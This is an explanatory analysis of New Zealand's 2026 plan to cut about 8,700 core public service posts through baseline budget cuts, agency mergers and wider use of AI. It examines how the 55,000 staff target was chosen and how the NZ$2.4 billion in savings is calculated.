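# New Zealand's plan to cut 8,700 public service jobs and expand the use of AI

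## The May 2026 plan and the argument for it

On 19 May 2026 New Zealand's finance minister, Nicola Willis, and public service minister, Paul Goldsmith, announced a plan to reduce the staff of government departments by about 8,700, to 55,000, by mid-2029. The plan also includes fewer departments, smaller operating budgets for most of them, and much wider use of artificial intelligence. Willis expects it to save NZ$2.4 billion (US$1.4 billion in Newsday's conversion) over four years. The government wants to spend the savings on health, schools, infrastructure, defence and police.

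Willis gave the details in a speech to a business lunch in Auckland, nine days before the annual Budget. In a joint statement, the National Party's *Public service to be overhauled* (2026), the two ministers said they wanted to reduce the number of agencies, digitise both the services people use and the systems behind them, and return staff numbers to "historic norms". Tighter budgets are meant to push departments towards all three.

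The budget cuts are "baseline savings", permanent percentage reductions in the operating budget an agency would otherwise receive each year. Most agencies lose 2 per cent from the 2026/27 financial year, a further 5 per cent from 2027/28 and another 5 per cent from 2028/29, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026). Ministers call this a "sinking lid".

Willis put the Government Chief Digital Officer, who oversees digital investment, in charge of the technology changes. The officer is to supervise the move of payroll, personnel, case management and other systems to the cloud, and to make the use of AI "a basic expectation for all public entities", in the words of the speech quoted in 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026). This covers a much wider group of entities than the staff cuts do.

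The staff figure is in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time employees count as one. Goldsmith called it an "in-principle target", meaning a stated aim with no legal force. Willis said agencies would have to report quarterly on their progress towards it.

### The core public service and the people in charge of it

The target covers the core public service, which by Willis's count consists of 39 departments and ministries. Their staff advise ministers, pay benefits, collect taxes, run prisons, check people and goods at the border, and look after conservation land. The target excludes teachers, doctors, nurses, police officers and soldiers. It also excludes employees of Crown entities, public bodies that ministers oversee but do not manage directly, such as Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals.

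Cabinet agreed to the programme as part of the 2026 Budget. Willis, the finance minister, sets the budgets on advice from the Treasury. Goldsmith's portfolio includes the Public Service Commission, the central agency that oversees departments and counts their staff. Its head, Public Service Commissioner Sir Brian Roche, played a large part in the plan. RNZ, the public broadcaster, obtained 16 official documents about it, and its article *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) calls him the architect of the changes. By August 2025 Roche had been working for some time on a model that would cut the core public service from 42 agencies (he counted slightly more than Willis) to between 15 and 20 over three to five years, with common technology and "a lot more AI". The day after the announcement, he defended the cuts in Newstalk ZB's *'We're up for the challenge'* (2026), saying the problem had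 built up over a long time.

Departments' chief executives, who are officials and not politicians, have to find the reductions. The New Zealand Treasury's *Public Service Transformation* (2026) lists the letters that passed on the instruction. On 19 May the Treasury, the Prime Minister's department and the Public Service Commission jointly wrote to each chief executive, while Willis and Goldsmith wrote to the ministers responsible for each department. Ten days later the Treasury wrote to the chief executives again about the next steps for cutting full-time-equivalent staff. The government had fixed the total in May and left most of the detail for later. Even the Public Service Commission had no specific plan for its own staff by 6 July, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *OIA 2026 0169 Information request regarding Public Service Overhaul* (2026).

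The plan's most active opponent is the Public Service Association (PSA), the country's largest trade union, which represents more than 95,000 members and others across central government, local councils and state-owned companies. On the day of the speech, the PSA (2026) warned that about one in seven roles could be cut and said that 55 per cent of the staff work outside Wellington, the capital. The plan also became an issue in the election of 7 November 2026, and a caretaker government was in office the following week, according to News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026).

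### Agencies exempt from the budget cuts

Some agencies keep their full budgets. The longest list comes from Coughlan, Ensor and Pearse (2026), in *Willis’ public service cuts to save $2.4b, 8700 jobs to go*, who covered the speech for the New Zealand Herald:

- in law and order, the police, the Department of Corrections (which runs the prisons), the Ministry of Justice, Crown Law (the government's lawyers) and the Serious Fraud Office
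- in defence and intelligence, the Defence Force, the Ministry of Defence, the Government Communications Security Bureau and the Security Intelligence Service
- in health and education, the Ministry of Health, the Education Review Office (which inspects schools) and the Ministry of Education, except for its work on tertiary education
- Oranga Tamariki, the ministry responsible for child protection
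- the agencies that serve Parliament.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs escaped the 2 per cent cut but is still on the list for the two larger ones, which Willis and the foreign minister, Winston Peters, were arguing about at the time of the Budget, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Budget 2026 at a glance*.

The police and the Defence Force are exempt from both the budget cuts and the staff target. Corrections and Oranga Tamariki are exempt only from the budget cuts. They belong to the core public service, so their employees count towards the 55,000. Officials expected Corrections to grow, and any prison officer it adds has to be offset by cutting a post elsewhere, most likely in a department whose budget is also shrinking.

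### Mergers and the new ministry

Willis argued that New Zealand has too many departments. She compared its 39 with 16 in Australia, 24 in the United Kingdom and about 12 in Finland, and promised to "significantly reduce" the number over three to five years. She did not say which departments would go. Agencies were to propose how to use common technology platforms to merge the work they do for citizens.

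Willis's example of "what is possible" was the Ministry of Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport (MCERT). Coughlan and colleagues reported that it combines the ministries for the environment, transport, and housing and urban development with part of the Department of Internal Affairs. The government had announced this merger in 2025, so it was the only part of the reorganisation already under way when Willis spoke. In a January 2026 Cabinet paper, the government described the new ministry as smaller and more focused than earlier "mega-ministries". Linzey quotes this passage in *Which “international best practice” informed “Planning and infrastructure arrangements”*, a request for the research behind that description. Tilo (2026) reported in *Newly launched ministry proposes to cut 400 jobs* that by October MCERT was open and proposing to cut 400 jobs, with 365 vacant roles among those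 affected.

Prime Minister Christopher Luxon gave two reasons for merging departments. The first was that central government had worked badly with local councils, which it has to deal with on housing, transport and the environment. The second was cost: Luxon said departments that each run their own computer services and pay their own bills have "endlessly duplicated" the same functions, and a merged department needs only one of each. He accepted that some departments would be better left apart.

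MCERT is probably a better model for the policy reason than for the rest of the programme, because the three ministries at its centre mostly write policy. The proposals Willis asked for concern services that people use directly, which have large case-management systems and many more staff.

David Seymour, the deputy prime minister and leader of the smaller ACT party, had suggested more drastic mergers earlier in the year, with the culture ministry absorbing the ministries for women, Pacific peoples, ethnic communities, seniors, youth and Māori development. He welcomed the May plan and asked for deeper cuts.

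### What the figure of 8,700 means

News coverage of the plan abroad could mislead readers. *New Zealand's government plans to cut 14% of public sector jobs* (Graham-McLay, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the government would "lay off" nearly 9,000 workers.

The 14 per cent is a share of the core public service, which had a little under 64,000 full-time-equivalent staff in December 2025. The public sector as most people understand the term is several times larger, since it also includes teachers, police officers and health workers. Health New Zealand alone has about 80,000 people on its payroll, and adding them to the core would bring the share down to roughly 6 per cent.

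It is also misleading to say that the government will "lay off" 8,700 people, because that figure is the difference between the number of staff employed in December 2025 and the number ministers want in mid-2029. Nobody had lost a job under the plan when Willis announced it. Ministers expect part of the reduction to come from natural attrition, which means leaving posts empty when people resign or retire. They did not say how large that part would be, but Luxon said, "Yes, there will be job losses over time."

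The 8,700 is also a net figure. If some departments grow, others will have to lose more than 8,700 posts between them, and Cabinet papers suggest the total lost could exceed 11,000, according to Tilo (2026), in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*. The figure also excludes earlier reductions, which had already shrunk the core public service by about 2,000 posts from its 2023 peak.

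### The government's case in four premises

The ministers never presented their case as a formal argument. Put together from the speech, the joint statement and the interviews around them, it rests on four premises:

1. The public service has grown larger than it needs to be.
2. Limits on budgets and staff numbers can shrink it without harming front-line services.
3. AI and shared systems can take over enough of the work.
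4. The savings exceed the costs.

Critics dispute every one of these points. They include the opposition Labour Party, the PSA and, in the essay *The push for a smaller public service*, the public policy researchers Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026).

The argument that the public service is too large starts with its growth. By the government's figures, it grew from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023, nearly three times the growth rate of the labour force. Back-office and support functions grew much faster than front-line roles in that period, according to the New Zealand Treasury. Goldsmith accepted that the Covid pandemic had made some of the growth necessary. Growth alone does not show that there are too many staff, so the ministers also used a standard based on the past, a core public service equal to about 1 per cent of the population. Its recent peak was 1.2 per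 cent. According to interest.co.nz's *Public Service transformation*, when Willis was asked why they chose that standard, she said the share had been at or below 1 per cent in 22 of the past 33 years, including years of Labour government.

The claim about budget and staff limits depends on where managers will choose to cut. Front-line staff serve the public directly; the back office covers policy, management, technology, legal, personnel and finance work. If the excess is in the back office, a chief executive with less money should be able to find the savings there and leave services alone. The government cuts budgets first and relies on the shortage to make departments more efficient; Willis said the cuts were meant to "reflect and drive" the efficiencies. She compared the methods to what any business considers routine, such as ending duplication and not replacing everyone who leaves. She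 also expected the government to hire more nurses and police officers, though neither group is part of the core public service.

The ministers began from the view that departments had been slow to adopt AI. Willis described parts of the back office as "an eighties relic" and said the public service had been "scared of AI". The Public Service Commission had been making a similar criticism in milder terms. Its *State of the Public Service Te Kahu Tuatini 2025* (2025) described a system of too many small, separate agencies that were slow to take up AI, and its *Briefings to the Incoming Minister for Public Service and Digitising Government* (2026) recommended shared platforms and AI-enabled services. On the radio the morning after the speech, Willis called AI "incredible" at reducing the time mundane tasks take (Newstalk ZB's *Let's get out of the 80s*, 2026).

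How much work AI has to take over depends on how much of the growth was unnecessary. A department can let a surplus post lapse without losing anything, but if the post involves necessary work, software or a merged team has to do it, or the department has to stop doing it. The ministers' joint statement doesn't estimate how many posts are surplus. Roche expected all of these routes to be necessary. He wrote to Goldsmith in April that the target would require a far more aggressive approach to AI, and that chief executives would also have to find programmes to stop, which governments had tried before "with very limited success".

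The $2.4 billion in savings averages $597 million a year, and about $2 billion of it comes from the later baseline cuts, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Public service transformation*. For the plan to pay for itself, the savings must exceed what the government spends on redundancy pay, new computer systems and the mergers. Ministers counted all of the savings in the 2026 Budget to help fund new spending, more than a year before the first of the 5 per cent cuts takes effect.

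## What the 55,000 target counts and how it was chosen

The government's first premise is that the public service has grown larger than it needs to be. The growth is easy to check because the Public Service Commission has figures for full-time-equivalent staff going back to 1993, but it is much harder to establish how many staff the public service needs.

The core public service consists of the organisations listed in a schedule to the Public Service Act 2020. The Public Service Commission's *State of the Public Service* (2025) lists 34 departments and five "departmental agencies", smaller bodies that a department hosts, as of June 2025, which probably explains Willis's count of 39. The police and the Defence Force are also departments in the everyday sense, but they have their own legislation and the Commission reports their staff separately, according to its *Information request regarding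 definition of a government department* (2026). Public bodies of every kind, including local councils, employed about 477,400 people in 2025, nearly a fifth of the country's workforce.

### Staff numbers since 2008

The figures up to 2021 in this table come from *New Zealand public servants graph fudges figures* (Driver, 2026), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP. The rest come from the Public Service Commission's *Workforce size*.

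| Date | Full-time-equivalent staff | Government in office |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 43,569 | Labour |
| June 2017 | 47,252 | National |
| June 2021 | 61,097 | Labour |
| June 2023 | 63,117 | Labour |
| December 2023 | 65,699 | National-led coalition |
| June 2025 | 62,654 | National-led coalition |
| December 2025 | 63,657 | National-led coalition |
| March 2026 | 64,535 | National-led coalition |
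| June 2026 | 63,912 | National-led coalition |

The ministers' figure of "more than 65,000 in 2023" is the December peak, a month after National took office. The acting commissioner at the time attributed the late rise to the Labour government's work programmes, so it is probably fair to count it as Labour's growth. Measuring to December 2023 instead of June 2023 raises the growth in staff numbers since June 2017 from 34 per cent to 39 per cent.

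RNZ put the workforce at 64,500 in early 2026, while the ministers worked from a figure a little under 64,000. Both are right, because RNZ rounded the March 2026 count and the ministers used the December 2025 one. RNZ also said the workforce was larger than when the government came in. That is true compared with September 2023, the last count before the change of government, when there were 64,222 staff, but not compared with December 2023.

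The public service, which ministers call too large, has grown under them as well as under Labour. It added 1,258 staff, or 2 per cent, in the year to June 2026. Corrections added 356, many of them prison officers. The Ministry of Education added 350, mainly to support children with learning needs, Inland Revenue added 349 to pursue unpaid tax, and the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and pensions, added 309. The Commission attributes the changes partly to government priorities and to money for new front-line services.

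Two days after the May announcement, National posted a graph that wrongly showed staff numbers falling under its 2008–2017 government, and several of its MPs shared it. Driver found that numbers rose by 3,683 over that period. The office of the MP who had authorised the graph accepted the error.

### The case that the growth was excessive

The government still has a strong case on the accurate figures. The public service grew by about 4.9 per cent a year from June 2017 to June 2023, compared with 0.9 per cent a year over the previous nine years. Willis had already made a similar comparison after the 2023/24 results, citing average increases of almost 5 per cent over the previous five years, according to Inside Government's *New spending data reflects downsized public sector*.

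The number of public servants rose by 16,400 between 2017 and December 2025, and population growth accounts for less than a third of that increase. In 2017 public servants were 0.98 per cent of the population. At the same ratio, New Zealand's population of 5.3 million would have had about 52,000 public servants in December 2025, which is 4,700 more than in 2017.

Covid explains part of the rise in staff numbers, but not when it happened. Numbers passed 61,000 in June 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and fell to about 60,400 a year later. They then rose by 5,300 in the eighteen months to December 2023. If departments had hired mainly for the pandemic, numbers would probably have kept falling once it was over.

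The mix of jobs changed as well. Inspectors and regulatory officers, one of the Public Service Commission's ten occupational groups and one that includes prison officers, fell to a record low of 17.8 per cent of staff in 2023. Information professionals, such as data analysts, project managers and advisers outside policy teams, reached what was then a record high of 14.9 per cent. This fits Goldsmith's claim that the back office had outgrown the front line.

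Labour also proposed cuts of 2 per cent late in its last term, and its leader, Chris Hipkins, later said the advice was that these would mostly remove vacant posts (Moir, 2026, *$2.4b savings in public service job cull, says govt*).

The broader argument is that public bodies rarely shrink unless someone makes them. The Washington Post editorial *A warning from New Zealand* (2026) treated the uproar over the plan as evidence of how hard it is to stop a government from "mindlessly growing". Roche told Newstalk ZB, more mildly, that the public service seems to reform itself only every 30 or 40 years and should look for efficiencies more constantly.

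This is good evidence that the public service of 2023 had posts the country could do without, but much weaker evidence of how many. By June 2025 departments had already reduced their staff by about 3,000 from the peak, and the growth figures don't show whether the remaining surplus was 1,000 posts or 10,000. The ministers relied on the 1 per cent norm to determine its size.

### One public servant per 100 people

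The target is 1 per cent of New Zealand's expected population in 2029. Official projections put that population at about 5.5 million, which gives 55,000, as the PSA union calculated in *Nicola Willis sets out reckless plan to savage public services* (2026). One per cent of the present population would be 53,000, so the target allows for some population growth.

Small changes in the ratio matter because each hundredth of a percentage point equals 550 posts. The ratio was 1.04 per cent in 2009, early in the last National government, and 0.98 per cent in 2017, when that government ended. With 5.5 million people, the 2009 ratio would allow 57,200 staff and the 2017 ratio 53,900. Either ratio could be described as a historical norm, and 1 per cent may appeal mainly because it is a round number.

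The 33 years that Willis cited are presumably all those since 1993 for which there are full-time-equivalent figures. The ratio was at or below 1 per cent in 22 of them, so New Zealand has usually managed with a public service of about that size, though this does not show that the service was large enough. Jonathan Boston, a professor of public policy who co-wrote the essay against the plan, told Driver that in 2017 there was "a widespread perception" that the public service was too small and lacked skills in several areas. He thought some growth was almost certainly inevitable.

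Earlier ministers also held the ratio down deliberately. The Public Service Commission told Goldsmith in its *Briefing to the Incoming Minister* (April 2026) that it had enforced staff caps for previous governments. The historical average therefore partly reflects what those governments allowed, making it a less useful guide to how many people the work required.

Population also doesn't measure the work very well. Prisons are the clearest example, because the number of officers depends on how many people the courts send to prison, and a prison needs staff around the clock. Ageing is another example, because the number of people receiving the state pension, about 941,500 in 2024/25, can rise much faster than the population. In PSA's *Poll* (2026), the union called the 1 per cent target "arbitrary" and asked the next government to fund services for an older population with greater social needs.

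The argument from ageing is weaker than the one from prisons, because pensions are regular payments and a well-designed system can handle many more of them without many more staff. For some work, the ratio even allows more staff than are needed. New Zealand needs one finance ministry whether it has five million people or six, so there is no obvious reason for policy departments to grow in step with the population.

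The agencies counted in the core also change. The Commission added the Security Intelligence Service to its departmental figures in June 2018, so some of the growth since 2017 is people who already worked for the state. Other changes reduce the count. The body that monitors Oranga Tamariki became an independent Crown entity in the year to June 2026, which removed 53 posts. A bill before Parliament in April proposed also making the agency that manages school buildings, then a unit of the Ministry of Education, a Crown entity. Transfers out of the core bring departmental numbers closer to the target without reducing the work taxpayers fund.

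The count excludes contractors and consultants. Departments' operating spending on them fell from $912 million in 2022/23 to $353 million in 2024/25, then rose to $442 million in 2025/26. The initial fall was much steeper than the fall in staff numbers over the same period, so the total number of people doing departments' work probably fell by more than the number of staff did.

### Comparisons with other countries

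Willis called the ratio of 1.2 per cent "out of step with international trends", in remarks carried by Good Morning America. The comparison in her speech was between numbers of departments, which are a poor guide to staff numbers because a country can divide the same workforce among 16 departments or 39.

Staffing figures from the United Kingdom partly support her. Its civil service had 524,000 full-time-equivalent staff in March 2026 (Markson, 2026, *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000*), or about 0.75 per cent of the population, well below New Zealand's share. But the two services do different work. For example, local councils employ most child-protection social workers in Britain, while in New Zealand Oranga Tamariki employs them and they count towards the 55,000. A small country also spreads the fixed cost of a government over fewer people.

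Willis's claim was about the trend, and the growth figures don't support it. Britain's civil service grew 36 per cent between June 2016 and December 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter*, which attributes the growth to leaving the European Union and to Covid. New Zealand's public service grew 35 per cent between June 2017 and December 2025. Both countries started from a low point. Britain may have hired too many people as well, but New Zealand's growth was similar to Britain's.

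Countries define their core public service differently, so it is easier to compare whole public sectors. High-income countries average 87 public employees per 1,000 people, according to World Bank data in Brookings' *Do policymakers underappreciate public employment*. New Zealand has 477,400 public employees, or about 90 per 1,000 people. The definitions probably don't match exactly, but New Zealand's public sector seems to be of ordinary size. It grew by 10.9 per cent over five years, compared with 3.7 per cent for the private sector. Most of its employees are outside the 55,000 target.

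### How officials and ministers arrived at 55,000

The official documents that RNZ obtained show that ministers and officials considered at least three figures in six months. The table compares each figure with the December 2025 workforce and the projected population of 5.5 million.

| Figure | When officials discussed it | Posts to cut | Share of staff | Staff per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
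| 57,400 | November 2025 | 6,257 | 9.8% | 1.04 |
| 60,000 | April 2026 | 3,657 | 5.7% | 1.09 |
| 55,000 | April and May 2026 | 8,657 | 13.6% | 1.00 |

In November 2025 officials were already cautious about a reduction to 57,400. They noted that the public service had not shrunk by so much since the reforms of the early 1990s, and that a cut of that size would put front-line services at risk. They had also forecast that staff numbers would grow by 4 per cent in 2026.

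In the new year, the government had still not decided whether to set a limit. The New Zealand Treasury's list of released papers includes an email of 10 February with advice on a staff cap for a meeting with Judith Collins, then the public service minister. When Goldsmith took over the portfolio in April, the Commission said in its briefing to him only that ministers were interested in "a possible FTE target" and that it was preparing advice with the Treasury.

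Officials were by then working on a model that would reduce the public service to 60,000 by 2029. Goldsmith told them to "think about 55,000 as a starting point", which more than doubled the cut. They replied that 55,000 could worsen the risks to departments' performance, and advised giving departments longer, perhaps until 2031. The later date would have slowed the average reduction from about 2,500 posts a year to about 1,600.

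Within days Roche had backed the 2029 date. He told Goldsmith that reaching 55,000 would be challenging and would require ministers and chief executives to tolerate more risk, but that he was open to an even lower number. He wanted ministers to treat the figure as "a minimum", evidently meaning the minimum reduction rather than the minimum number of staff. He expected the cuts to be "noisy" in public and promised to defend them strongly.

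The Treasury's list dates the Cabinet paper on the programme to 28 April. RNZ also describes a 4 May document that sought Cabinet's agreement to the target of 55,000 by mid-2029 and called the milestones ambitious. Most of that document was blanked out before release. RNZ found scores of pages in all the released advice on the reasons for cutting to 60,000 or 55,000, but little detailed modelling of how departments would make the cuts, what they would save or what the extra AI would cost.

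Roche's support matters because he is the official responsible for the performance of departments and he knew the objections. But his reason differed from the one ministers gave publicly. He wanted a figure low enough that "the full impact and value of AI is captured", along with a new look at how departments deliver services. He was forecasting how few staff the public service could need after a successful transformation, while Willis's norm claims that it has too many now. If 8,700 posts were already surplus, departments could cut them without waiting for AI, and it would be hard to understand why officials asked for two more years.

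### From 8,700 posts to more than 11,000

The figure of 8,700 is rounded up from 8,657. By June 2026 the gap between the workforce and the target had widened to 8,912. The June figure is better because the target is also due at mid-year, and staff numbers usually rise in the second half of the calendar year and fall in the first.

Departments would have to shed about 3,000 posts a year from then on. In the last round of cuts, between December 2023 and June 2025, they shed about 2,000 a year, and numbers then began to rise again. The new plan requires them to sustain the faster pace for twice as long.

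The higher figure of more than 11,000 includes the cuts needed to offset roughly 2,400 new roles that Budget decisions created over two years, according to Cabinet papers reported by the newspaper The Post and summarised by Tilo. Adding these to the 8,912 gives about 11,300 existing posts, nearly 18 per cent of the June workforce. The true number could be somewhat lower, because the June count already includes any new roles that departments had filled by then.

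### The effect of sparing some departments

If every department cut the same share of its staff, each would lose 13.9 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that the Commission later asked chief executives to model. Equal cuts are unlikely, though, because departments with protected budgets, such as Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and most of Education, are under much less pressure to cut staff.

The effect on the other departments if these three keep all their staff can be estimated from the Commission's figures. The Commission reports each large change as both a number and a percentage, which is enough to work out a department's size. Corrections, for instance, added 356 staff, an increase of 3.3 per cent, so it had about 11,100 by June 2026. The same method gives about 4,800 for Oranga Tamariki and 4,200 for Education.

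| Departments that keep all their staff | Staff in the other departments | Cut the others need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,900 | 13.9% |
| Corrections | 52,800 | 16.9% |
| Corrections and Oranga Tamariki | 48,000 | 18.6% |
| Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and Education | 43,800 | 20.3% |

Even the last row is optimistic, because it leaves out the Ministry of Justice, which is also exempt from the budget cuts, and assumes that Corrections stops growing. If Corrections adds 356 people a year until 2029, the others have to cut nearly 23 per cent.

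The largest department without an exemption is probably the Ministry of Social Development, with about 9,100 staff. The government might want to spare it too if it is reluctant to cut the people who pay benefits. In that case, if Corrections stayed at its present size, the remaining departments would lose more than a quarter of their staff. Those departments include Inland Revenue, which has just hired several hundred people to pursue unpaid tax.

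### Front line and back office

The ministers say departments can find these posts in the back office, which in the advice RNZ obtained includes information professionals as well as managers, policy analysts and support staff. But no government-wide rule says which posts are back office and which are front line. In *Request for information on the definition of a government department* (2026), the McGuinness Institute, a Wellington think tank, asked the Public Service Commission for one. The institute had noticed that the Department of Conservation divided its staff into "frontline" and "backbone" in its 2021 annual report, and into "field-based" and "office-based" in 2024. The Commission replied in July 2026 that it had no formula for classifying employees and had issued no guidance. In an earlier reply, about the previous round of cuts, it had said that each agency interpreted the government's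 expectations for itself.

Estimates of the front line's size therefore vary. By late 2025, officials were telling ministers that the back office outnumbered the front line by 4,500. If every post belongs to one or the other, the front line makes up about 46 per cent of staff. In the 2025 Public Service Census, a survey of employees, just over 39 per cent of respondents said they had customer-facing roles. The two occupational groups that the Public Service Commission describes as mainly delivering services to the public make up 37 per cent of staff. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by almost 6,000 posts, about two-thirds of the planned cut.

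Reclassifying jobs can also change the apparent size of the front line. In its 2026 figures, the Commission moved about 500 "central processing officers" from the group that contains social, health and education workers to the clerical group. This brought the first group's share to its lowest level since 2008, although it would have risen slightly without the change. Anyone using these groups to check whether ministers had protected the front line would have seen a fall caused only by the reclassification.

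Some jobs are hard to classify as front-line or back-office. A payroll technician at Corrections never meets a prisoner, so the job is back-office if the test is contact with the public. Payroll is also a strong candidate for a shared system, since every department runs one and none needs its own way of doing it. But if the technician leaves before the new system works, prison officers may not be paid properly, and front-line work will suffer within about two weeks.

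A technician who maintains the benefits system at the Ministry of Social Development is a harder case. A case manager's mistake affects one family, while a mistake in the payment software can affect everyone on the same benefit, including people who have never dealt with the staff responsible. PSA (2026) blamed job cuts at the ministry for errors in which 6,270 pensioners missed winter energy payments and 14,450 people had their benefits wrongly cut. The union's explanation is open to doubt because the ministry's total staff grew in the year to June 2026, though it may still have lost people whose knowledge mattered.

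In July the Department of Conservation proposed abolishing 65 technology roles, 17 of them vacant, and creating 40 new ones, according to PSA's *AI and cost-cutting drive big upheaval for half of DOC's IT team* (2026). Rangers depend on that team to monitor pest traps and cameras, follow bird breeding programmes and stay in contact from remote areas. The release also mentions a network of AI-equipped traps on the Heaphy Track, a long walking route, that saves rangers time. The union opposes the cuts and has reason to stress the harm, but its description of the team's work is specific and suggests that rangers' output depends partly on office staff.

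A more useful test would probably be how soon a service gets worse if a post stays empty, and for how many people. By that test, the benefits technician is closer to the front line than many staff who meet the public. A policy analyst is further away, although losing enough analysts may lead to badly designed laws years later.

Hipkins told Moir that public service jobs include social workers, prison staff, border officers and conservation workers, and that there was no way to cut up to 10,000 people without reducing front-line services. By the officials' count, the back office of about 34,000 is large enough to absorb the whole reduction, but it would lose about a quarter of its posts to meet the net target, and about a third once departments have offset the newly funded roles.

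The Commission doubted that departments could make cuts that large without consequences. It told ministers that many back-office roles "support frontline services indirectly", and that cutting them without careful management could damage services and the adoption of new technology. In its advice, the back office includes the technology staff who would have to install the shared systems and AI tools meant to replace the lost labour.

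## Budget cuts and the staff cap as ways to shrink agencies

The ministers' second premise is that limits on budgets and staff numbers can shrink the public service without harming front-line services. The plan uses both. A budget cut gives an agency less money and lets its chief executive decide what to give up, while a staff cap limits how many people the agency employs without reducing its budget. The target of 55,000 staff isn't legally binding, but the quarterly reporting probably makes it work much like a cap.

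### How the cuts add up to $2.4 billion

Suppose an agency has a baseline of $100 million a year. The 2 per cent cut saves $2 million in 2026/27 and, because it is permanent, in every later year. A 5 per cent cut in 2027/28 brings the annual saving to $7 million, and another in 2028/29 brings it to $12 million. There is no new cut in 2029/30, so the saving stays at $12 million. Over the four years the government saves $33 million.

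This assumes that every percentage applies to the original $100 million. If each cut applied to what the previous one left, the total would be about $32 million. The savings tables in the New Zealand Treasury's *Summary of Initiatives* (2026) show that the Treasury takes both 5 per cent cuts from the same base. The cuts save $393 million in 2027/28 and exactly double that, $786 million, in each of the next two years. A 2028/29 cut taken from the reduced base would have added only about $373 million.

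The table below spreads the 2 per cent savings evenly over the four years, which is close to what most agencies did.

| Financial year | From the 2% cut | From the 5% cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $106m | – | $106m |
| 2027/28 | $106m | $393m | $499m |
| 2028/29 | $106m | $786m | $892m |
| 2029/30 | $106m | $786m | $892m |
| Four years | $424m | $1,965m | $2,389m |

The savings total about $2.4 billion. The New Zealand Treasury's *Budget at a Glance* (2026) splits this into $424 million and $2 billion, the same two amounts with the larger one rounded up. The savings average $597 million a year, but three-quarters of the money comes in the last two years, and annual savings don't reach the average until 2028/29.

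The percentages apply to what the Treasury calls an "eligible base of discretionary spending", which excludes money for benefits and pensions. The savings imply a base of about $7.9 billion for the 5 per cent cuts and $5.3 billion for the 2 per cent cut. Three agencies with no 2 per cent target account for almost all of the difference: the Ministry of Social Development, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, and the Prime Minister's department.

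The real cut will be larger than 12 per cent for most agencies, because a baseline doesn't rise automatically with wages and prices. An agency that needs more money for pay rises has to ask for it in a later Budget. If costs rose by 2 per cent a year and the agency in the example got nothing extra, the $88 million it had left in 2028/29 would buy only what $83 million buys now.

### Where the $2.4 billion figure came from

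The $2.4 billion in savings was calculated by multiplying agencies' budgets by a set of percentages. Although the ministers announced the savings, the job cuts and the AI programme together, the figure is not an estimate of what the government would save by replacing 8,700 people with software, and it doesn't depend on how well AI works.

The Treasury itemises the 2 per cent savings by department, with a short description of each. The $1,965 million from the 5 per cent cuts is a single entry, not assigned to any area of spending. The Treasury gives each agency's share of it, but only general examples of how agencies will find the money. These include merging back-office functions, consolidating property, scaling back low-value programmes and reducing staff, but not using AI.

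The dates of officials' advice also suggest that the percentages didn't come from a count of jobs. The New Zealand Treasury's *Key Documents Portfolio* (2026), a list of the papers behind the Budget, includes advice dated 9 May 2025 on baseline savings. That was six months before officials discussed reducing the public service to 57,400 and nine months before the Treasury's email about a staff cap. A paper on the "final FTE impacts" of the Budget is dated 20 May 2026, the day after Willis's speech.

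The Public Service Commission expected standardising back-office systems to save $160 million, according to Crimp in *Govt to target back-office staff to slash billions*. That is about a fifteenth of the $2.4 billion.

The expected savings still roughly match the job cuts. The public service workforce cost $7.04 billion in 2025/26, or about $110,000 per full-time-equivalent employee (Poole, 2026, *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service*). At that rate, the $892 million a year that the government expects to save from 2028/29 would pay for about 8,100 posts. But the savings and the job cuts do not all come from the same agencies. Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and most of the Ministry of Education employ nearly a third of the core public service and contribute nothing to the savings. If the other departments cut the whole $892 million from their payrolls, they would lose more than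 18 per cent of their staff.

The government has already relied on this money to stay within its own spending limit. The Budget's net new operating spending averages $2.1 billion a year, below the limit of $2.4 billion. Without the 5 per cent cuts, which average $491 million a year over the four years, it would have averaged about $2.6 billion. A later government that cancels the cuts will have to borrow more, raise taxes or find the money elsewhere.

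Nearly a third of the savings from the 5 per cent cuts must come from the three agencies with no 2 per cent target. The Ministry of Social Development alone accounts for $470 million, more than twice as much as any other agency. The three agencies' share is probably the least certain part of the $2.4 billion, because the Ministry of Social Development pays benefits to people who can't easily wait and Peters was still contesting the Foreign Affairs cuts when the Budget came out.

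### What agencies gave up to meet the 2 per cent cut

The 2 per cent savings are the best available evidence of what chief executives cut when the Treasury sets a percentage and leaves the choice to them. Some made the kind of cuts ministers hoped for. The Ministry for Primary Industries, which oversees farming, fishing and biosecurity, is to save $13.2 million a year on contracts, property, digital services and support functions while keeping its core services.

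Other agencies found savings outside their own offices. The Ministry for Culture and Heritage is spreading its cut across every organisation it funds from the arts budget, including the national museum, the symphony orchestra, the Royal New Zealand Ballet and RNZ. These organisations' employees do not count towards the 55,000. The Ministry of Education's savings in tertiary education come partly from lower funding for tuition and training from January 2028, which pays for teaching students, not administration.

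The Ministry for Women will save $200,000 a year by no longer funding the Public Service Commission's taskforce on the gender pay gap. Transport savings include money left over because drug and alcohol assessments cost less than expected, and funding for a programme the government had already cancelled.

These all reduce planned government spending, but few of them work the way Willis described, with a shortage of money forcing a department to become more efficient. A department can also meet a target by passing the cut on, returning money it wasn't going to need, or doing less. Returning unneeded money is the least painful of these, but most of it can be returned only once, and the cuts still to come are five times as large.

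In its advice on the 2024 Budget, the New Zealand Treasury said baseline reductions were effective at delivering large savings but called them "a blunt tool", because governments often set the targets without seeing how agencies will meet them. It expected some agencies to become more efficient and others to change their policies or reduce the quantity or quality of their services.

### The 2024 budget cuts

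The coalition had already tried percentage cuts on a larger scale in 2024, when Willis asked ministries and agencies to find back-office savings of 6.5 to 7.5 per cent. Some delivered much more, while Foreign Affairs delivered less than 1 per cent, according to RNZ (2024). Treasury officials had objected that there was "not a clear rationale" for treating that ministry differently.

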